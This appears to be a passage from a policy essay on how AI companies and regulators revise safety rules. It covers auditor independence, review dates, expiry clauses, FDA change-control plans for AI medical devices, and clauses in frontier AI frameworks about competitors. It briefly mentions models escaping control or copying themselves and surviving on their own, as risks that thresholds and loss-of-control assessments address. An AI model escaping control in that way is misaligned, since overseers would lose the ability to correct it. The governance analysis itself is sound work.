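The auditor's independence is harder to secure. Companies pay their financial auditors, and when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor had been earning more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress then set up a board to inspect auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They also propose that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. Companies would use standard contracts so they cannot shop around for a lenient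 auditor.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but it still depends on the companies for access. It could evaluate DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement because anyone can download them, but it needs Anthropic's permission to examine Claude's weights or Anthropic's internal records. If Anthropic ended the arrangement because it disliked a review, METR could protest but would have no right to regain access.

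## Setting the terms of revision in advance

An auditor's job is easier if the rule-maker has written down beforehand when it will revise a rule, who will decide and what evidence they will need, because the auditor can then check whether each revision followed those terms. If a company promises a board vote before it changes any threshold and then changes one without a vote, an outsider can object without proving that the new threshold is worse.

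### Four ways to plan a revision

The simplest way to set the terms of revision in advance is to fix a review date. Five of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 had one. Microsoft promised to discuss improvements every six months, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon promised a review at least once a year. G42 promised an annual review by outsiders. SB 53 now requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. A review date guarantees little more than that somebody will look at the rule. OpenAI, for example, promised to "review and potentially update" its framework, which it could do without changing anything.

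An expiry clause forces a decision, because the rule lapses unless somebody renews it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it did not renew the ban when it expired in 2004. Congress also put an expiry date on sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Expiry suits emergency measures such as England's lockdown regulations, since the government has to justify keeping them. It suits safety promises less well, because a company could escape an expiring promise to test its models by doing nothing.

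A trigger starts a revision when a specified event occurs or a measurement reaches a set level. G42 promised to define a more advanced capability threshold when a model reached one of its existing ones. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, reserved the right to raise its thresholds if public evidence showed that stronger models could spread freely without significant risk of catastrophe. Its board would have to approve the change, with advice from outside experts. Triggers keep a rule up to date as long as somebody takes the measurement and has no incentive to get it wrong.

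A legislature can also let an agency update one number without reopening the whole law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models face extra duties if training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations, unless they can show that the model does not pose the risks the law is aimed at. The European Commission can change that number through these steps:

1. It consults experts from the member states.
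2. It adopts the change as a delegated act, a binding measure made under power from the legislature, and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either one stops the change.
4. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

The Commission may use this power only to keep the law in line with the technology, for example when better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing. Parliament or the Council can take the power back at any time. The Commission is much freer to revise its guidelines, where it can change the one-third limit for modified models whenever it sees fit. California's legislature kept more control under SB 53. A state department will recommend each year whether to update definitions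 such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can change them.

### Planning to learn

A rule-maker can follow such a procedure perfectly and still revise badly if it has learned nothing since the last version. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, set two conditions for planned adaptation. The rule-maker must commit in advance to re-evaluating the policy from scratch, and it must make a systematic effort to gather new facts for it.

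Some American programmes met only one of these conditions. The federal road safety agency, for example, actively studied how well its past rules had worked, but staff who spoke to the researchers knew of no case where it had used these studies to adjust those rules.

McCray and colleagues also argued that scheduling a review creates demand for research into whether a decision was right, because scientists and their funders know when the answer will matter. If everyone treats the decision as permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for that research.

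Their best example is the American limit on fine particles in the air. Since 1980 the EPA has had to review its main air quality standards every five years. Congress gave the agency more money for particle research than it had asked for, and set up a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews. Early policy focused on visible black smoke. Studies then showed that smaller particles were most strongly linked to illness, so the agency moved its limit to particles under 10 micrometres across and later to those under 2.5.

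The idea has since spread to newer technologies. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 conference of the International Risk Governance Council that discussed driverless cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, and the economist Lori Bennear have distinguished automatic adjustments, which follow from the data by a formula, from discretionary ones, which officials decide on after reviewing the data.

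American income tax brackets rise automatically with inflation, while the EPA decides for itself whether to change an air quality limit. Automatic adjustment keeps rule-makers from making whatever decision is convenient for them. But a formula will keep adjusting the rule even after the number it depends on no longer measures what it used to, so automatic adjustment works best for simple quantities that people already agree how to measure. Few measurements of AI models are that simple and widely agreed on yet.

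### Whether planned reviews happen

Agencies often promise reviews and then do not hold them. McCray and colleagues looked for planned adaptation in American regulation, mainly of health, safety and the environment, and found 32 possible cases. Six were promises to review existing rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of these had led to a review. Nor could they confirm that the Federal Aviation Administration had ever carried out its plan to ask the public regularly for its "worst three" rules.

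Only five programmes qualified, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The search was informal and is now more than fifteen years old, so it probably missed some. Even these successful programmes had trouble keeping to a timetable. The EPA often missed its five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. The human nutrition standards had a review about every five years until they lost their core funding in 1995. Since then, each review has had to wait until somebody assembles a group of sponsors.

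However, rules can change even when few reviews are planned. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues traced what happened to 183 federal rules in four programmes after agencies issued them.

| Programme | Rules traced | Rules the agency revised at least once |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, toxic air pollutants | 81 | 67 |
| EPA, tests of chemicals | 21 | 21 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration, workplace hazards | 40 | 22 |
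| Federal Communications Commission, broadcasting | 41 | 23 |
| All four | 183 | 133 (73 percent) |

The agencies made 462 revisions, about two and a half for each original rule. Only a third went through notice and comment. More than 99 percent seem unrelated to the formal reviews that presidents and Congress have ordered since the 1970s. That figure is based on the agencies' own explanations, but an agency that had held a review for the White House would probably have mentioned it to get credit. The researchers chose the four programmes deliberately, so the percentages may not hold for the rest of government.

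The two studies are compatible. Agencies revise their rules a lot, but mostly because someone, often a company that has to comply, has noticed a problem. Nearly three-quarters of the revisions to the chemical testing rules recorded agreements that the EPA had negotiated with manufacturers. The agency revised one of these rules five times in six years without inviting comments. Each revision looked minor, but together they changed the rule significantly.

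Wagner and colleagues see advantages in making rules easy to revise. An agency can then make a rule strict at first, because companies will soon report whatever is unworkable. But companies will not report that a rule is too lax, and the people it protects may not know. Companies that pay to comply with a rule will complain whether or not a review is scheduled, so scheduled reviews are most useful to people who would never have asked for one.

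### What makers of AI medical devices may change

The FDA uses a more detailed kind of advance planning for AI medical devices. A company that makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally has to apply to the FDA again. That is awkward for AI software, which developers improve by retraining it on new data. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The agency's guidance on AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan have three parts:

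1. A description of each planned change, specific enough to test, including whether every copy of the device will get the same update or hospitals will get different ones.
2. A protocol for making the changes. It covers what data the company will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and by what margin, and how the company will deliver the update and tell users.
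3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without applying again, as long as the company follows the protocol and keeps records. It cannot use the plan to release a version that fails the tests.

In a 2019 discussion paper that led up to this system, the FDA imagined software for intensive care units that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while still catching real emergencies. If the retrained version does this and the maker has followed its protocol, the maker can release it to hospitals immediately. But if the retrained version can also predict instability fifteen minutes ahead, the maker cannot sell it for that purpose without a review, because doctors would be using it for something the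 FDA has never assessed.

A plan generally doesn't cover a new use, a change it doesn't describe, or a change made by a method other than the one it sets out. Rewriting the plan usually takes a new application too. A company that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally.

Many makers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, Congress requires them to compare theirs with the version the FDA originally reviewed. Otherwise a series of small updates could move the standard for everyone.

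The system's main strength is that the maker sets the pass mark before it knows how the new version will score, and somebody else approves it. Anthropic and OpenAI have had neither safeguard when revising their thresholds. The weakness is that the FDA does not normally see the test results before an update reaches patients, although an inspector can ask for the records later. The public gets at most a summary of the plan.

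An AI company could borrow much of this design for its safety framework. It could list the parts it expects to revise, such as which tests it runs, and state what a replacement test would have to show. Changes to anything else would go to the board. But with no regulator like the FDA to approve the plan, the company would still be approving it itself.

### Clauses about competitors

Some companies have also planned for a rival being less careful than they are. In the GovAI brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks took competitors' models into account. This could mean that a company lowers its safeguards because a similar model with weaker ones is already available.

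| Company and date of text | How another company's model can matter | Duty to announce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires | Must acknowledge the change publicly and share supporting information |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic might lower the safeguards it requires | Must acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act |
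| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security levels if public models with weaker security are about as capable | None in the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if the harm could not happen without that particular model | None in the clause |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It counts only the help a model gives beyond available tools, including open-weight models | None in the clause |
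| Amazon, February 2025 | It counts only the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools, which may include other models | None in the clause |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Before OpenAI can adjust its requirements in an area of risk, it must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

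Meta's approach is the hardest for outsiders to follow because its threshold depends on a comparison with rivals' models. If a rival releases a model that could help with the same attack, Meta's model may no longer count as critical. Meta would not have changed its rule or lowered a safeguard, so it would have nothing to announce.

In February 2026 Anthropic reversed its clause. The commitments in Appendix A of its current policy require it to do more when competitors behave in certain ways. Two of the three apply to "highly capable" models, which cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development as long as it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that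 has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying if necessary. The third commitment isn't limited to such models. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though it won't necessarily delay anything.

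These commitments are less demanding than they look. Amodei himself says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a lasting lead. The condition that covers every competitor is not met if even one is careless. The company has said it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and the delay it announced in November 2026 seems to be an example. In those cases, though, the company decides for itself whether to pause.

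The companies all decide for themselves whether their conditions are met. Anthropic has one useful check on this. If the argument that rivals pose similar risks is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. When Anthropic relies on that argument because it judges the industry's overall risk to be high, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. But Appendix A doesn't require the company to announce that one of its scenarios has begun or ended, so outsiders might never learn if, for example, Anthropic thought it had a lead in March and no longer thought so in May.

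OpenAI also keeps its safeguards as they are if it cannot confirm what a rival has done, while Anthropic's stricter commitments do not apply if it cannot find strong evidence about its rivals. OpenAI's rule is better here, because good evidence about a competitor's safeguards is usually hard to get.

Williams and colleagues explain that, to justify lowering its safeguards in response to a rival, a company would have to show that the rival's model has crossed a threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not add to the danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had definitively crossed the relevant threshold. Judging a rival's model is harder, because competitors keep some safeguards secret and testing a model from outside does not reveal all of them.

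Even with perfect information, a second unsafe model can add to the risk. A terrorist may not know about the first one, may find it too hard to use, or may get more help from the two together. Risks that come from the model itself also add up. If each of two models had a 1 percent chance of escaping control, having both would roughly double the chance of an escape.

Small increases can add up in the same way. Suppose companies regard a 5 percent increase in total risk as too small to matter. Ten such increases in a row would raise the total by about 63 percent, and each company could honestly say that its contribution had been minor.

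There is still a fair case for writing such clauses down. A company under pressure from a careless rival may weaken its safeguards with or without one, and can always rewrite the whole framework. OpenAI's clause at least obliges it to say publicly what it is doing and why. Invoking a clause may also weaken a company's position in court, because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a company that recognised a danger, guarded against it and then stopped could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

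### When the conditions turn out to be wrong

The main objection to planning revisions in advance is that people plan for the wrong things, and Anthropic's record supports it. Under the company's first policy, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have automatically brought in stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and speed up work on stronger safeguards without automatically requiring them, because it no longer thought that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for those safeguards. In the same revision it dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between its current models and a threshold, explaining that the science was not mature enough to set a precise margin. Anthropic has since had to reword its threshold for automated research repeatedly.

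The particle limits suggest that a rule-maker can safely commit early to dates for reviewing its rules. When Congress wrote the five-year schedule into law in 1977, it could not have known that the important particles would turn out to be smaller than 2.5 micrometres. The schedule still worked because it fixed when the EPA would look again without fixing what it would find. McCray and colleagues noticed that all five programmes also kept the people who assessed the evidence separate from those who decided on the rule. A rule-maker can safely commit to this separation early too, because neither it nor the review dates depend on predicting the technology. Predictions about which ability will be dangerous, or how a rival will behave, are much more likely to need changing.

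The procedure for cases nobody foresaw also matters. When an unplanned change to a medical device could significantly affect safety, the maker has to go back to the FDA, so a gap in the plan causes delay without weakening protection. When Appendix A does not cover a situation, Anthropic decides what to do. An incomplete list of conditions is much less dangerous if the strict procedure applies to everything not on the list.

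Setting the terms of revision in advance does not help if the rule-maker can drop them when they become inconvenient. In 2008, just after revising the ozone standard, EPA administrator Stephen Johnson asked Congress to remove the requirement to repeat the process every five years. Wagner and colleagues report that he did not succeed. The reviews had often been late, but the agency could not abolish them. In all five programmes McCray and colleagues identified, the pressure to adapt had come from outside the regulator.

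A company's revision procedure has no such protection. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The board could change that procedure in the same way, without the Trust's agreement. A company could make its procedure harder to escape by letting ordinary revisions take effect at once but delaying any change to the procedure itself until after its next major release.
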